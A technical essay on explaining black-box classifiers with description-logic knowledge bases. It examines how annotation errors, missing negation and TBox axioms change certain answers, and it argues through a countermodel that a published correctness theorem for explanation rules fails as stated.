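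More recent work reports some numbers, but few are error rates for whole descriptions. *OCCAM* uses a multimodal language model (one that takes images as well as text) to list the concepts in a photograph and a segmentation model to locate them, then discards any it can't locate. This produced usable regions for 99.6% of the images in one dataset. In another, between 66% and 68% of the regions matched a human-drawn outline well enough to count as hits. These percentages are not error rates for an ABox, because the test covered only one concept per image, the one closest in meaning to the correct label. It didn't check the other listed concepts or look for objects the model had left out. The evaluation also weighted each region by a heat map of the classifier's sensitivity, so a miss may be due to the classifier rather than the description.

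Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, come closer to the Athens format. They asked four multimodal models to classify images from a few labelled examples under five conditions. In the first, the models gave only the class, and in the most formal, they also had to justify it with a small TBox and ABox. Average classification accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.1% as the required explanations became more formal. A separate language model rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on several scales, including whether every claim was visible in the image, but neither the accuracy figures nor these ratings show what share of the assertions was false.

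An ABox produced in this way would not suit an explanation dataset, because the same model chose the class and wrote the facts that support it. The model that describes the exemplars would have to work without knowing the class. Even then, it might make the same mistakes as the classifier. If both mistake shaded rubber for metal, for example, the false assertions will match the classifier's outputs and seem to explain them.

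In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) present FLUENT, a system that uses measured error rates for individual concepts when it scores possible explanations. They train a separate predictor for each concept, such as "fuzzy body" for bees, and use labelled images to estimate how often it misses the concept and how often it reports it when it is absent. The estimates are less reliable in the bee experiment because the data behind them was not fully independent.

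An ABox cannot record a predictor's error rates, because an assertion is either in it or not. Suppose that 20 of 100 bees have fuzzy bodies, and that the predictor finds 18 of them but also reports a fuzzy body for 4 of the other 80. If the builder enters every detection, the ABox will contain 22 assertions, 4 of them false, and will lack 2 true ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false assertions but leave out more true ones. To choose a threshold, the builder needs to know how each kind of error affects the explanations.

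### Missing, wrong and inseparable facts

In the five-patient example, the query for exemplars with a sore throat and a lung finding returns p3, p4 and p5, which are exactly the positive set for MedicalAdvice.

Suppose the annotator forgets to include the assertion DryCough(s6). Patient p4 still has the finding s6, but s6 is a cough in some models and not in others. So p4 is no longer a certain answer to the query for a sore throat and a lung finding, and the query returns only p3 and p5. The explanation covers fewer cases than it should, but it isn't false.

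Leaving out SoreThroat(s1) does more damage. As with the forgotten Exemplar(p1), the query for a sore throat no longer returns p1, so the classifier wrongly appears to send everyone with a sore throat to a doctor. Under the open-world assumption, the condition of p1's throat is unknown, and the reasoner doesn't conclude that it is healthy. But the certain answers include only patients who provably have a sore throat, so p1's absence can still mislead the reader about the classifier.

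Query answering is monotonic, so a wrongly added assertion can only add answers to a query, just as a missing one can only remove them. If the annotator gives p2 a sore throat by mistake, the query for a sore throat and a lung finding also returns p2. The classifier put p2 in the other class, so an accurate description of its behaviour now appears to have an exception.

If the annotator confuses two terms and enters p5's loose cough as a dry one, the query for dry coughs wrongly returns p5 and the query for loose coughs misses it. A query for coughs in general still returns the same patients, because the axioms class both kinds as coughs.

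A consistency check finds few of these errors. The TBox for CLEVR-Hans3 has no axiom to rule out an object that is both a cube and a sphere, though one would be easy to add. But no axiom could detect a grey cube that the ABox lists as brown, because a cube can be either colour. *OCCAM* runs a reasoner over its finished graph to check that each link connects the right types of thing, but this does not check whether the graph matches the pictures either.

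Problems can arise even when every assertion is true. The journal paper considers what would happen if the dataset also gave the length of each recording and every patient with a sore throat had a short one. Suppose the ABox asserts ShortRecording for p1, p3, p4 and p5 but not for p2, whose recording is long. The queries {Exemplar(x), hasFinding(x, y), SoreThroat(y)} and {Exemplar(x), ShortRecording(x)} then both return p1, p3, p4 and p5. If a lung finding is added to either query, it returns exactly the positive set. Any measure that compares answers with classifier outputs will therefore score the two explanations equally, even though one concerns the patient's illness and the other concerns the length of the recording.

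If the ABox omits the lengths of the recordings, the doctor sees only the explanation about sore throats and can't tell that another explanation also fits. A larger vocabulary at least makes the ambiguity visible. Resolving it requires exemplars with only one of the two properties, such as a patient with a sore throat and a long recording.

CLEVR-Hans3 provides such exemplars by design. The large cubes of class 1 are always grey in the training pictures but not in the test pictures, which serve as the exemplars. With cough recordings, someone would have to suspect that length matters before they could choose such exemplars.

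### Absence and the digit 1

A doctor who has examined p1 may know that he has no cough. Most description logics can express this with the complement sign ¬, meaning "not", so the ABox could assert that p1 belongs to ¬∃hasFinding.Cough. But the queries have no "not", so no query could select patients without a cough. The group's algorithms are also designed for ABoxes that contain only plain assertions, which apply a concept name or a role name to individuals.

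The ABox can convey some negative information indirectly. Every mushroom has exactly one cap shape, so a row that lists a flat cap rules out a bell-shaped one, and a query for flat caps excludes bell-shaped ones without using "not". Likewise, a solid that CLEVR's metadata lists as red is not grey. This works for properties that have exactly one value from a known list, but it can't convey that a picture contains no grey cube.

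Mirhaji and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each concept as either present or absent in an image. Their rule for the green metallic sweat bee requires a green head, a green thorax and pollen on the hind legs, and it excludes any bee with a fuzzy body or dense hair on its hind legs. Someone or something must therefore decide whether each concept is present in each image. The Visual Genome dataset, with 1,155 concepts and 273 photographs, would require over 315,000 decisions, although many would follow from WordNet's hierarchy.

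The digit 1 shows the limits of a description without negative facts. People often write it as one upright stroke, which the ridge detector turns into a line with these properties:

Line90deg(l), Long(l), TopCenter(l), MidCenter(l), BotCenter(l)

A 4 often has the same vertical stroke as a 1. In the group's results, five of the images that the network correctly classified as 4 each contain a long vertical line through the same three cells, along with other lines. Every assertion about the 1 therefore has a counterpart in the description of such a 4. Any query that returns the 1 must also return the 4, because variables that match the line in the 1 can also match the corresponding line in the 4. Adding conditions doesn't help, because the 1 fails any condition that the 4 fails. The 1 differs in having no other lines, but the ABox doesn't contain this fact.

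The group could distinguish a few 1s from other digits, but only by features that most 1s lack. The best of its queries for 1 that returned no images from other classes required a second, short line at the bottom and covered 2 of the 30 images that the network classified as 1.

The journal paper attributes this failure to the open-world assumption but defends the assumption because it allows for incomplete descriptions. The group plans to add negation to its rules, though it expects that keeping the method's guarantees will be hard.

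The argument for incomplete descriptions is weaker for MNIST, where a program produced the whole list of lines and could also have counted them. The builder could add a concept such as SingleLine and assert it of every image in which the detector found exactly one line. Because this is a positive assertion, queries could use it to separate a plain 1 from a 4 without negation. However, the detector's errors would carry over, so a 1 whose stroke the detector split in two would not get the label.

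## Which axioms change the answers and which do not

In the five-patient example, the experts recorded sore throats, dyspnoea, dry coughs and loose coughs. The more general concept names Cough, LungFinding and Finding occur only in the six axioms of the TBox, so a query that contains one of them has no answers unless the axioms connect it to something the experts recorded.

### The five patients with and without the TBox

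The table below gives the certain answers to six queries, four of which come from *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*. Each query also contains the condition Exemplar(x), so the first row stands for

{Exemplar(x), hasFinding(x, y), SoreThroat(y), hasFinding(x, z), LungFinding(z)}.

| Query for patients with | Answers without the axioms | Answers with all six axioms |
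|---|---|---|
| a sore throat and a lung finding | nobody | p3, p4, p5 |
| a cough | nobody | p4, p5 |
| a lung finding | nobody | p2, p3, p4, p5 |
| a finding | nobody | p1, p2, p3, p4, p5 |
| a sore throat | p1, p3, p4, p5 | p1, p3, p4, p5 |
| dyspnoea | p2, p3 | p2, p3 |

Patient p4 shows how the axioms work in the first row. The ABox contains SoreThroat(s5) and DryCough(s6). One axiom makes s6 a cough, and another makes every cough a lung finding, so p4 meets both conditions. Patient p3 meets them through dyspnoea, which is also a lung finding.

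Without the axioms, the query for a finding has no answers, even though the ABox links every patient to something through hasFinding. The logic does not connect the role name hasFinding to the concept name Finding. The query requires something that provably belongs to Finding, and without the axioms nothing does.

Deleting the axioms one at a time shows which answers depend on which axiom. The next table omits the queries for a sore throat and for dyspnoea because no deletion changes their answers.

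| Deleted axiom | Sore throat and lung finding | Cough | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LooseCough ⊑ Cough | p3, p4 | p4 | all five |
| DryCough ⊑ Cough | p3, p5 | p5 | all five |
| Cough ⊑ LungFinding | p3 | p4, p5 | all five |
| Dyspnoea ⊑ LungFinding | p4, p5 | p4, p5 | all but p2 |
| LungFinding ⊑ Finding | p3, p4, p5 | p4, p5 | all but p2 |
| SoreThroat ⊑ Finding | p3, p4, p5 | p4, p5 | all but p1 |

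When a TBox contains only inclusions between concept names, as this one does, we can predict the table by working backwards from the query. An axiom can affect the query if its right-hand side is a concept in the query or the left-hand side of an axiom we have already found. Starting from Cough, we find only the axioms about dry and loose coughs. We don't find Cough ⊑ LungFinding, because it has Cough on the left and the more general concept on the right. No axiom has SoreThroat or Dyspnoea on the right, so deleting axioms doesn't affect the queries for them.

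However, deleting axioms one at a time can hide their importance. Patients p3, p4 and p5 remain in the last column because each has both a sore throat and a lung finding, and either is enough to prove that they have a finding. Deleting only LungFinding ⊑ Finding or only SoreThroat ⊑ Finding removes one patient from the query's answers, but deleting both removes all five.

### Other types of axiom

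A role inclusion states that one relation implies another, as a concept inclusion does for classes. Suppose the clinic recorded p1's sore throat as hasMainComplaint(p1, s1) instead of hasFinding(p1, s1). Without further axioms, the query for a sore throat misses p1 and returns exactly the patients whom the classifier sends to a doctor. Adding the role inclusion hasMainComplaint ⊑ hasFinding puts p1 back in the answers, so the query no longer matches the classifier exactly. A missing role inclusion can therefore make an explanation look better than it is, just as a missing assertion can.

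A domain axiom assigns a class to everything that has a given relation to something, and a range axiom assigns a class to everything the relation points to. *Modular Reuse of Ontologies* (Cuenca Grau, Horrocks and colleagues, 2008) uses the domain axiom ∃hasFocus.⊤ ⊑ Project, which makes anything with a focus a project. In the cough example, ∃hasFinding.⊤ ⊑ Patient would make all five exemplars patients. A query for patients would then return all five, which is correct but does not help distinguish the classifier's two classes.

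The corresponding range axiom is ⊤ ⊑ ∀hasFinding.Finding. The concept ∀r.C, read "has only", covers things whose r-relations lead only to members of C, including things with no r-relations. The axiom implies that s1 to s8 are findings, so the query for a finding would return all five patients even without LungFinding ⊑ Finding and SoreThroat ⊑ Finding. It would also classify a hospital ward as a finding if someone entered hasFinding(p2, ward3) by mistake.

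An axiom with a "has some" concept on its right-hand side can change the answers by implying that unnamed things exist. Cuenca Grau and colleagues define cystic fibrosis as a fibrosis that has some location in the pancreas and some genetic origin. If a sixth patient, p6, has cystic fibrosis, a query for patients with a finding located in a pancreas returns p6, although there is no named pancreas in the ABox. A query for pancreases returns nothing, because only named individuals can be answers. An exemplar in an explanation dataset can therefore satisfy a condition through an unnamed thing, but the exemplar itself must be named.

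It is also hard to establish that two unnamed individuals are the same. Suppose the TBox contains SoreThroat ⊑ ∃affects.Throat and DryCough ⊑ ∃affects.Throat. A query for patients whose sore throat and dry cough affect the same throat does not return p4, although p4 has both findings. The axioms guarantee a throat for each finding, but no axiom limits a patient to one throat, so in some models the two throats are different.

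With disjunction, an ontology may entail that one of two things holds without entailing either one. For example, if the ontology contains the axiom Cough ⊑ DryCough ⊔ LooseCough and the expert has entered only "cough" for patient p6, the cough is dry in some models and loose in others. Patient p6 is therefore not a certain answer to the query for dry coughs or to the query for loose ones. Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2018) give the same example in abstract form in *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* and point out that the axiom would change the answers to a query with "or". The Athens group's queries, however, have no "or".

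It would be wrong to conclude that disjunctive axioms never affect these queries. Suppose p6's recording contains three coughs in a row. The expert marks c1 as dry, c3 as loose and c2 only as a cough, and links them with followedBy(c1, c2) and followedBy(c2, c3). Now consider the query

{Exemplar(x), hasFinding(x, y), DryCough(y), followedBy(y, z), LooseCough(z)},

which asks for patients with a dry cough directly followed by a loose one. If c2 is dry, c2 and c3 are such a pair. If c2 is loose, c1 and c2 are. By the axiom there is no other possibility, so p6 is a certain answer, although the matching pair differs from model to model. Without the axiom, c2 might be neither dry nor loose, and p6 is not an answer. Another example from Botoeva and colleagues has this structure, and the reasoning resembles the argument about Iokaste's children.

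### Disjointness and inconsistency

A disjointness axiom prevents anything from belonging to two classes at once. For example, under the axiom DryCough ⊓ LooseCough ⊑ ⊥, where ⊥ is the empty class, no cough can be both dry and loose. Adding this axiom to the five-patient knowledge base changes no query answers, because none of the findings in it is both dry and loose.

Suppose, though, that two experts disagree about p4's cough and enter their opinions under the same name, so the ABox contains both DryCough(s6) and LooseCough(s6). Without the disjointness axiom, the query for loose coughs wrongly returns p4 as well as p5, but answers about other patients remain right. With the axiom, the knowledge base has no models, so every individual trivially counts as an answer in all of them.

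The query for dyspnoea then returns all 13 names in the vocabulary, the patients p1 to p5 and the findings s1 to s8. The condition Exemplar(x) no longer excludes the findings. One wrong assertion about p4 makes every query return these same 13 names, so the answers contain no information about any patient, and no query can match the positive set.

Disjointness axioms are still worth including because they let a consistency check find contradictions that would otherwise go unnoticed. But this only helps if someone runs the check. A program that used only the inclusion axioms would classify s6 as both dry and loose and still produce normal-looking answers.

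### When an axiom leaves the answers unchanged

Adding an axiom that the knowledge base already implies doesn't change the certain answers. For example, DryCough ⊑ LungFinding follows from DryCough ⊑ Cough and Cough ⊑ LungFinding, so every model already satisfies it and the set of models stays the same. The added axiom could still matter if someone later deleted Cough ⊑ LungFinding. In that case, p4 would remain among the patients with a sore throat and a lung finding, and only p5 would drop out.

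An axiom also has no effect on a query whose terms it cannot reach. Working backwards from the query finds such axioms, and working forwards from the ABox finds others that have no effect. The inclusion Pneumonia ⊑ LungFinding has a relevant concept on its right-hand side, but it adds no answers because none of the five patients has pneumonia. With inclusions between names, an axiom changes a query's answers only if it lies on a path from a recorded term to a term in the query. Even then, another path may already provide the same answers. This holds only if the knowledge base stays consistent, because a contradiction anywhere affects every query.

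The disjointness axiom for dry and loose coughs adds no answers to a query without "not". The same holds for any axiom that only rules things out if the knowledge base is consistent and Horn, but it can fail otherwise. Roughly, a Horn TBox has no "or" on the right-hand side of an inclusion and no "not" or "has only" on the left. This restriction is useful because, as Botoeva and colleagues explain, a consistent Horn knowledge base has a universal model, a single model that gives the same answers to queries as the whole knowledge base. For the five patients, the universal model contains the 13 named things with exactly the labels and links that the knowledge base implies.

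The result about prohibitions follows from the universal model. Let K be a Horn knowledge base with universal model U, and add an axiom C ⊑ ⊥, where C contains only concept names, conjunctions and "has some" restrictions.

1. Suppose U contains a member of C. Whether C has a member is itself a conjunctive query, one without an answer variable. Since U gives the same answers as K, every model of K must then contain a member of C.
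2. In that case no model of K satisfies the new axiom, so the enlarged knowledge base is inconsistent.
3. If the enlarged knowledge base is consistent, U therefore contains no member of C and is still a model.
4. Any individual that was not a certain answer before fails the query in U, so it is still not a certain answer. Because adding axioms never removes answers, the answers are the same as before.

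Disjunction breaks this argument because a knowledge base that contains it may have no universal model. If p6 has a cough of unspecified kind and all coughs are dry or loose, any single model must settle on at least one kind and so produces an answer that is not certain. This allows a prohibition to add answers. Suppose the expert has also recorded that p6's cough brings up phlegm:

- ABox: Exemplar(p6), hasFinding(p6, c), Cough(c), WithPhlegm(c)
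- TBox: Cough ⊑ DryCough ⊔ LooseCough

The query for loose coughs doesn't return p6 without the axiom DryCough ⊓ WithPhlegm ⊑ ⊥, which means that no dry cough brings up phlegm. Adding it keeps the knowledge base consistent but rules out that c is dry. c must then be loose, so the query returns p6, even though the axiom itself doesn't place anything in a class.

Prohibitions that involve counting can change the answers even in Horn knowledge bases. Suppose p4's sore throat s5 affects a body part t, which the expert has recorded as inflamed but not as a throat, and the TBox contains SoreThroat ⊑ ∃affects.Throat. A query for patients with a finding that affects an inflamed throat does not return p4, because s5 might affect an unnamed throat as well as t. If we add an axiom that no finding affects more than one thing, the unnamed throat must be t, and p4 becomes an answer. The proof above does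 not cover this axiom because a conjunctive query can't require two things to be different.

### Conservative extensions and modules

In logic, a conservative extension adds to a theory without changing its existing consequences. Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006), in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, argue that after changing an ontology one should know whether the result is a conservative extension of the original, because otherwise applications that use it may behave unexpectedly. In the deductive version, which Cuenca Grau and colleagues use, an ontology O conservatively extends a smaller ontology O₁ if every axiom in O₁'s vocabulary that follows from O already follows from O₁.

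Explanations need a test for conservative extension that compares answers to queries. A knowledge base K₂ that contains K₁ is a query-conservative extension of K₁ if every conjunctive query in K₁'s vocabulary has the same certain answers over both. The disjointness axiom for coughs passes this test, but it fails the deductive test because it is itself a new consequence in the old vocabulary. Applying the deductive test to an explanation dataset would therefore flag some changes that cannot affect any explanation.

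Definitions of new terms pass both tests. For example, we could define ThroatAndLung as ∃hasFinding.SoreThroat ⊓ ∃hasFinding.LungFinding. Any model of the old knowledge base becomes a model of the new one if we give ThroatAndLung exactly the members that satisfy its definition, so no query in the old vocabulary gains an answer. A query can now pick out p3, p4 and p5 with one condition instead of several, but it could already pick them out.

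The comparison also depends on the data. Botoeva and colleagues show that a knowledge base with the fact A(c) and the axiom A ⊑ B gives the same answers as one with the facts A(c) and B(c) and no axioms. Materialisation uses this equivalence to replace axioms with the assertions they imply, which is safe only while the data stays the same. If a new patient has a dry cough, the axiom DryCough ⊑ Cough classifies it as a cough, but the old assertion Cough(s6) applies only to s6.

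Checking conservativity for all possible queries or consequences can be very hard. In *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*, Lutz, Walther and Wolter (2007) prove that the deductive problem is complete for doubly exponential time in one expressive description logic and undecidable when nominals are added to that logic. In *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2020) prove that the query version is also complete for doubly exponential time in a range of Horn logics whose axioms can use roles in reverse. The check is much easier in EL, the simple logic of the cough example, which has only ⊤, conjunction and "has some". According to Botoeva and colleagues, an algorithm can compare the answers of two EL knowledge bases in polynomial time. Someone who only wants to know whether a new axiom affects one particular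 explanation can run that explanation's query before and after adding the axiom.

Cuenca Grau and colleagues give an example of how an extension can go wrong. An engineer is writing an ontology of research projects and imports a medical ontology in which every case of cystic fibrosis is a genetic disorder. He wants to add that every project with a focus on cystic fibrosis also has a focus on genetic disorder, but he writes

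∀hasFocus.CysticFibrosis ⊑ ∃hasFocus.GeneticDisorder.

The left-hand side means "has only cystic fibrosis as a focus", which includes everything with no focus. The axiom therefore implies that everything has a focus, so everything is a project by the domain axiom for hasFocus. The engineer also wrote an axiom that no project is both a genetic disorder and cystic fibrosis. Since everything is a project, nothing can be both. But all cystic fibrosis is a genetic disorder, so there can be no cystic fibrosis.

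The combined ontology is still consistent as long as nobody has cystic fibrosis. In an explanation dataset, its answers would look normal until the first exemplar with the disease was added. Then every query would return every name. It is therefore worth checking both that a TBox is consistent and that each of its concepts can have members.

A module is a part of an ontology that can stand in for the whole for a given set of terms. This is useful because medical ontologies are large. SNOMED CT has more than 300,000 concept names, of which the cough example uses a handful. Cuenca Grau and colleagues show on five medical axioms that one can't choose a module just by looking for the relevant terms:

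- M1: CysticFibrosis ≡ Fibrosis ⊓ ∃locatedIn.Pancreas ⊓ ∃hasOrigin.GeneticOrigin
- M2: GeneticFibrosis ≡ Fibrosis ⊓ ∃hasOrigin.GeneticOrigin
- M3: Fibrosis ⊓ ∃locatedIn.Pancreas ⊑ GeneticFibrosis
- M4: GeneticFibrosis ⊑ GeneticDisorder
- M5: an axiom that associates a certain gene with cystic fibrosis

If the terms of interest are CysticFibrosis and GeneticDisorder, the only consequence that matters is that CysticFibrosis is a kind of GeneticDisorder. This follows from M1, M2 and M4, and also from M1, M3 and M4, so there are two minimal modules. Deleting M2 or M3 alone changes nothing, but if both are deleted, the consequence no longer follows. M5 mentions cystic fibrosis but is in neither module. The first module includes M2, even though that axiom mentions neither term.

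Practical tools usually look for modules that are safe but not necessarily minimal. One method, which Botoeva and colleagues describe, starts with a list of relevant names and an empty module. For each axiom, it replaces every concept name not on the list, and every "has some" restriction whose role is not on the list, with ⊥. If the result is true in every interpretation, the method leaves the axiom out. Otherwise it adds the axiom to the module and the axiom's names to the list, and it continues until there is nothing more to add.

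For an explanation dataset, the list should start with the names in both the ABox and the query. The method then leaves out Pneumonia ⊑ LungFinding, because no patient has pneumonia and ⊥ ⊑ LungFinding is true whatever LungFinding means. For the cough query it keeps all six original axioms, though only two affect the answers. For example, it keeps Cough ⊑ LungFinding because Cough ⊑ ⊥ is not true in every interpretation. *Ontology Module Extraction via Datalog Reasoning* (2014) describes such methods as easy to implement and effective in practice, but cites evidence that their modules can be much larger than necessary.

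In a simple hierarchy, the method keeps the recorded terms and everything above them. The Athens group did the same when it used WordNet for Visual Genome.

### Which groups an explanation can describe

These axioms determine only which groups of exemplars a query can select and which terms it can use. They don't affect the classifier's outputs, so the positive set for MedicalAdvice is {p3, p4, p5} with any TBox or none.

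Five patients can form 31 non-empty groups. Without the axioms, queries can describe six of them: all five patients, the four with sore throats, the two with dyspnoea, and p3, p4 and p5 individually. The six axioms add three more: {p4, p5}, {p2, p3, p4, p5} and {p3, p4, p5}. The positive set happens to be one of these three. Without the axioms, covering it would take three queries: one for a sore throat with dyspnoea, one for a dry cough and one for a loose cough.

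The same effect can be larger in photographs, because the axioms can generalise several conditions at once. Dervakos and colleagues found a rule for pictures that an image classifier labels as domestic animals. The rule requires the picture to show an animal wearing an artifact, which covers both dogs with collars and cats with bowties. Without the WordNet hierarchy, each combination would need its own rule.

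The explanation depends on decisions about the ontology that have nothing to do with the classifier. If the TBox lacked Dyspnoea ⊑ LungFinding, no single query would return exactly p3, p4 and p5, even though the recordings, the annotations and the classifier's outputs would be the same. A failure to find an exact explanation may therefore mean only that the ontology has no term for what the exemplars share, not that the classifier behaves irregularly. How general the terms should be is a separate choice that depends on the reader.

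Axioms can also remove a group from the list, even though they never remove an answer from a query. Suppose the expert had described p4's cough only as a cough, not as a dry one. With no axioms, the query for a cough returns p4 alone. Once LooseCough ⊑ Cough is added to the TBox, the query returns p5 too, and no other query isolates p4, because p5 now satisfies every condition that p4 does. This is an improvement, because if a classifier had picked out only p4, the explanation "has a cough" would have seemed exact only because the knowledge base lacked the axiom that a loose cough is a cough.

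Some groups can't be described whatever TBox we use. Patient p1 has a sore throat, and p3 has a sore throat and dyspnoea. Every query that returns p1 also returns p3, whatever axioms we add, provided they don't mention the patients or their findings by name. To see why, take any model and change only what two names refer to, so that p1 refers to the same person as p3 and s1 to the same sore throat as s3. Everything the ABox asserts about p1 is still true, and so are the axioms, so this is also a model. If p1 is a certain answer, it is an answer in this model, where it is the same person as p3. So p3 is an answer in the original model, and since that could have been any model, p3 is a certain answer too.

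The same argument applies to p2 and p3, who both have dyspnoea. With any TBox of this kind, a query that returns either of the NoMedicalAdvice patients also returns p3, whom the classifier sends to a doctor. The argument also explains why a better ontology of pen strokes would not separate the handwritten 1 from a 4 with the same stroke. In both cases, separating them requires another assertion in the ABox.

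## Explanation rules and what a correct rule guarantees

A query selects a group of exemplars without mentioning the classifier. To explain a class, the Athens group turns the query into an if-then rule that ends in the name of that class. The group also defines when a rule is correct and gives a theorem that reduces correctness to comparing two sets of exemplars. The comparison is a sensible test, but the theorem is false as stated, which affects what a reader can conclude from a correct rule.

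### From queries to rules

An explanation rule for a class C has the form

Exemplar(x), c₁, …, cₙ → C(x),

where each cᵢ is a condition such as SoreThroat(y) or hasFinding(x, y). The commas mean "and", and the rule applies to everything that the variables could stand for. For example, the rule

Exemplar(x), hasFinding(x, y), SoreThroat(y), hasFinding(x, z), LungFinding(z) → MedicalAdvice(x)

means that the classifier outputs MedicalAdvice for every exemplar with a sore throat and a lung finding. Removing the arrow and the class name leaves the rule's query. The conditions are sufficient for the class but need not be necessary, so the classifier may also output MedicalAdvice for patients who don't meet them.

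The conditions contain only variables, so a rule can't single out p4 by naming the finding s6. *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* also requires the conditions to be connected, meaning that a chain of roles links every variable to x. Without this requirement, someone could write the rule Exemplar(x), Dyspnoea(y) → MedicalAdvice(x). Its query returns all five patients because it only requires that somebody has dyspnoea.

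### Precision, recall and degree

Three scores compare a query's certain answers with the positive set:

- Precision is the share of the certain answers that lie in the positive set.
- Recall is the share of the positive set that the query returns.
- Degree is the number of exemplars in both sets, divided by the number in at least one of them.

The journal paper applies them to four rules for MedicalAdvice, whose positive set is {p3, p4, p5}. The last column lists each rule's exceptions, the patients who meet its conditions but whom the classifier puts in the other class.

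| Rule for patients with | Certain answers | Precision | Recall | Degree | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a sore throat and a lung finding | p3, p4, p5 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | none |
| a cough | p4, p5 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | none |
| a sore throat | p1, p3, p4, p5 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | p1 |
| dyspnoea | p2, p3 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 1/4 = 0.25 | p2 |

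For the dyspnoea rule, only p3 is in both sets, while p2, p3, p4 and p5 are each in at least one, so the degree is 1/4. Exceptions lower precision, patients whom the rule misses lower recall, and both lower degree. If the two sets overlap, the scores satisfy

1/degree = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1.

For the dyspnoea rule, this gives 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. A rule's degree therefore equals its recall when its precision is 1, and its precision when its recall is 1.

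Liartis and colleagues introduced all three scores in the 2021 workshop paper and named the different kinds of match. In their terms, the rule about a sore throat and a lung finding is an exact explanation. The cough rule is an under-explanation because all its answers are positive but it misses p3. The sore-throat rule is an over-explanation because it covers the whole positive set and also returns p1.

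The scores also apply to a set of rules, whose certain answers are all the exemplars that at least one rule returns. Combining the cough rule with a rule for patients who have both a sore throat and dyspnoea adds p3, which gives the set a precision and a recall of 1. A set also has every exception that its individual rules have. The sore-throat rule and the dyspnoea rule together return all five patients, so their recall is 1 but their precision is only 3/5, with p1 and p2 as exceptions.

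### The published definition of correctness

It would be natural to define a correct rule as one without exceptions. Dervakos and colleagues instead define correctness through entailment. They temporarily add two things to the knowledge base S:

- a closing axiom, Exemplar ⊑ {p1} ⊔ {p2} ⊔ {p3} ⊔ {p4} ⊔ {p5}, which means that there are no exemplars besides the five listed;
- the classifier's positive results, MedicalAdvice(p3), MedicalAdvice(p4) and MedicalAdvice(p5).

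A rule is correct if the enlarged knowledge base S⁺ entails it, which means that the rule holds in every model of S⁺.

The definition needs the closing axiom to rule out unnamed exemplars. Suppose the classifier had output MedicalAdvice for all five patients. Every rule for MedicalAdvice should then be correct, since no exemplar could contradict it. But without the closing axiom, some model contains a sixth, unnamed exemplar who has a sore throat and does not belong to MedicalAdvice. The sore-throat rule fails in that model, so the knowledge base does not entail it. Any other rule for MedicalAdvice can fail in the same way, unless nothing could meet its conditions. With the closing axiom, every exemplar has to be one of the five patients, all of whom belong to MedicalAdvice, so the rules hold.

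New axioms can add certain answers to a query, but these additions do not. Suppose an individual a is not a certain answer to a rule's query over S. The following steps show that it is not a certain answer over S⁺ either:

1. Some model of S has no match for a.
2. Change this model so that Exemplar contains only the five patients and MedicalAdvice contains only p3, p4 and p5.
3. The result is still a model of S. The TBox does not mention Exemplar, the ABox requires only the five patients to be exemplars, and S does not mention MedicalAdvice at all.
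4. The result also satisfies the closing axiom and includes the positive results, so it is a model of S⁺.
5. Removing members from Exemplar can't create a match, and the query does not mention MedicalAdvice. So there is still no match for a.

Step 3 relies on the restrictions that the definition of an explanation dataset places on where Exemplar and the class names may occur. Step 5 relies on a restriction missing from the published definition of a rule. That definition allows any concept name in a rule's conditions, including the class names, so it permits the trivial rule "if the class is MedicalAdvice, the class is MedicalAdvice".

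### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 of Dervakos and colleagues states that a rule is correct if and only if all its query's certain answers lie in the positive set:

ρ is correct ⇔ cert(q, S) ⊆ pos(F, EN, C),

where ρ is the rule and q its query. If this were true, nobody would have to test a rule against every model. It would be enough to compute the certain answers, run the classifier on the exemplars and compare the two lists.

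For the first direction of the proof, suppose S⁺ entails the rule and the exemplar e is a certain answer. In every model of S⁺, e meets the rule's conditions, so the rule places e in the class. The only statements about the class in S⁺ are the classifier's positive results, so e must be in the positive set.

The argument for this direction assumes that S is consistent. If S is inconsistent, every rule is correct by the published definition, but the certain answers to every query include names outside the positive set. The argument also assumes that S doesn't force an exemplar outside the positive set to be identical to one inside it, for example through axioms that limit how many things of some kind can exist.

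For the converse, suppose that all the certain answers lie in the positive set. Every certain answer then belongs to the class in every model of S⁺, but the proof's conclusion that the rule holds in every model does not follow. A rule applies to whatever meets its conditions in a given model, and an exemplar may meet them in some models but not others. Such an exemplar is not a certain answer, so the assumption does not place it in the class.

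### A model in which the rule fails

The rule about a sore throat and a lung finding is a counterexample. Its certain answers are exactly the positive set, so it is correct according to Theorem 1. Now consider the following interpretation:

- The domain contains the 13 named patients and findings, with all the labels and links that S implies, and one unnamed thing d.
- d is a dry cough, and therefore also a cough, a lung finding and a finding.
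- hasFinding links p1 to d as well as to the sore throat s1.
- Exemplar contains p1 to p5, and MedicalAdvice contains p3, p4 and p5.

All 21 assertions in the ABox still hold, because the interpretation only adds to what S implies. The six axioms hold for d as well as for the named findings. The closing axiom and the positive results also hold, so the interpretation is a model of S⁺. The assignment x = p1, y = s1, z = d satisfies all the rule's conditions, but p1 is not in MedicalAdvice, so the rule fails in this model. S⁺ therefore does not entail the rule, which means the rule is not correct by the published definition. The cough rule fails in the same model, also because of p1.

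The counterexample works equally well if p1 is linked to a named individual, such as p5's loose cough s8, instead of the unnamed d. The closing axiom can't prevent either version, because it fixes which individuals are exemplars but not what is true of them.

This model is also plausible, since p1's recording is of a cough that the experts did not enter as a finding. According to the journal paper, a patient with no recorded dyspnoea may still have it, because someone may have overlooked the symptom.

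S⁺ entails no rule for MedicalAdvice whose conditions avoid the class names. The counterexample is a model in which every clinical concept contains all 13 named things, hasFinding links everything to everything, and Exemplar and MedicalAdvice stay as they were. This model is medically absurd, since it classifies patients as coughs, but nothing in S rules it out. Both sides of each inclusion contain everything, so all six axioms hold. If every variable in such a rule stands for p1, all the rule's conditions are met, but p1 is still not in MedicalAdvice, so the rule is false in this model.

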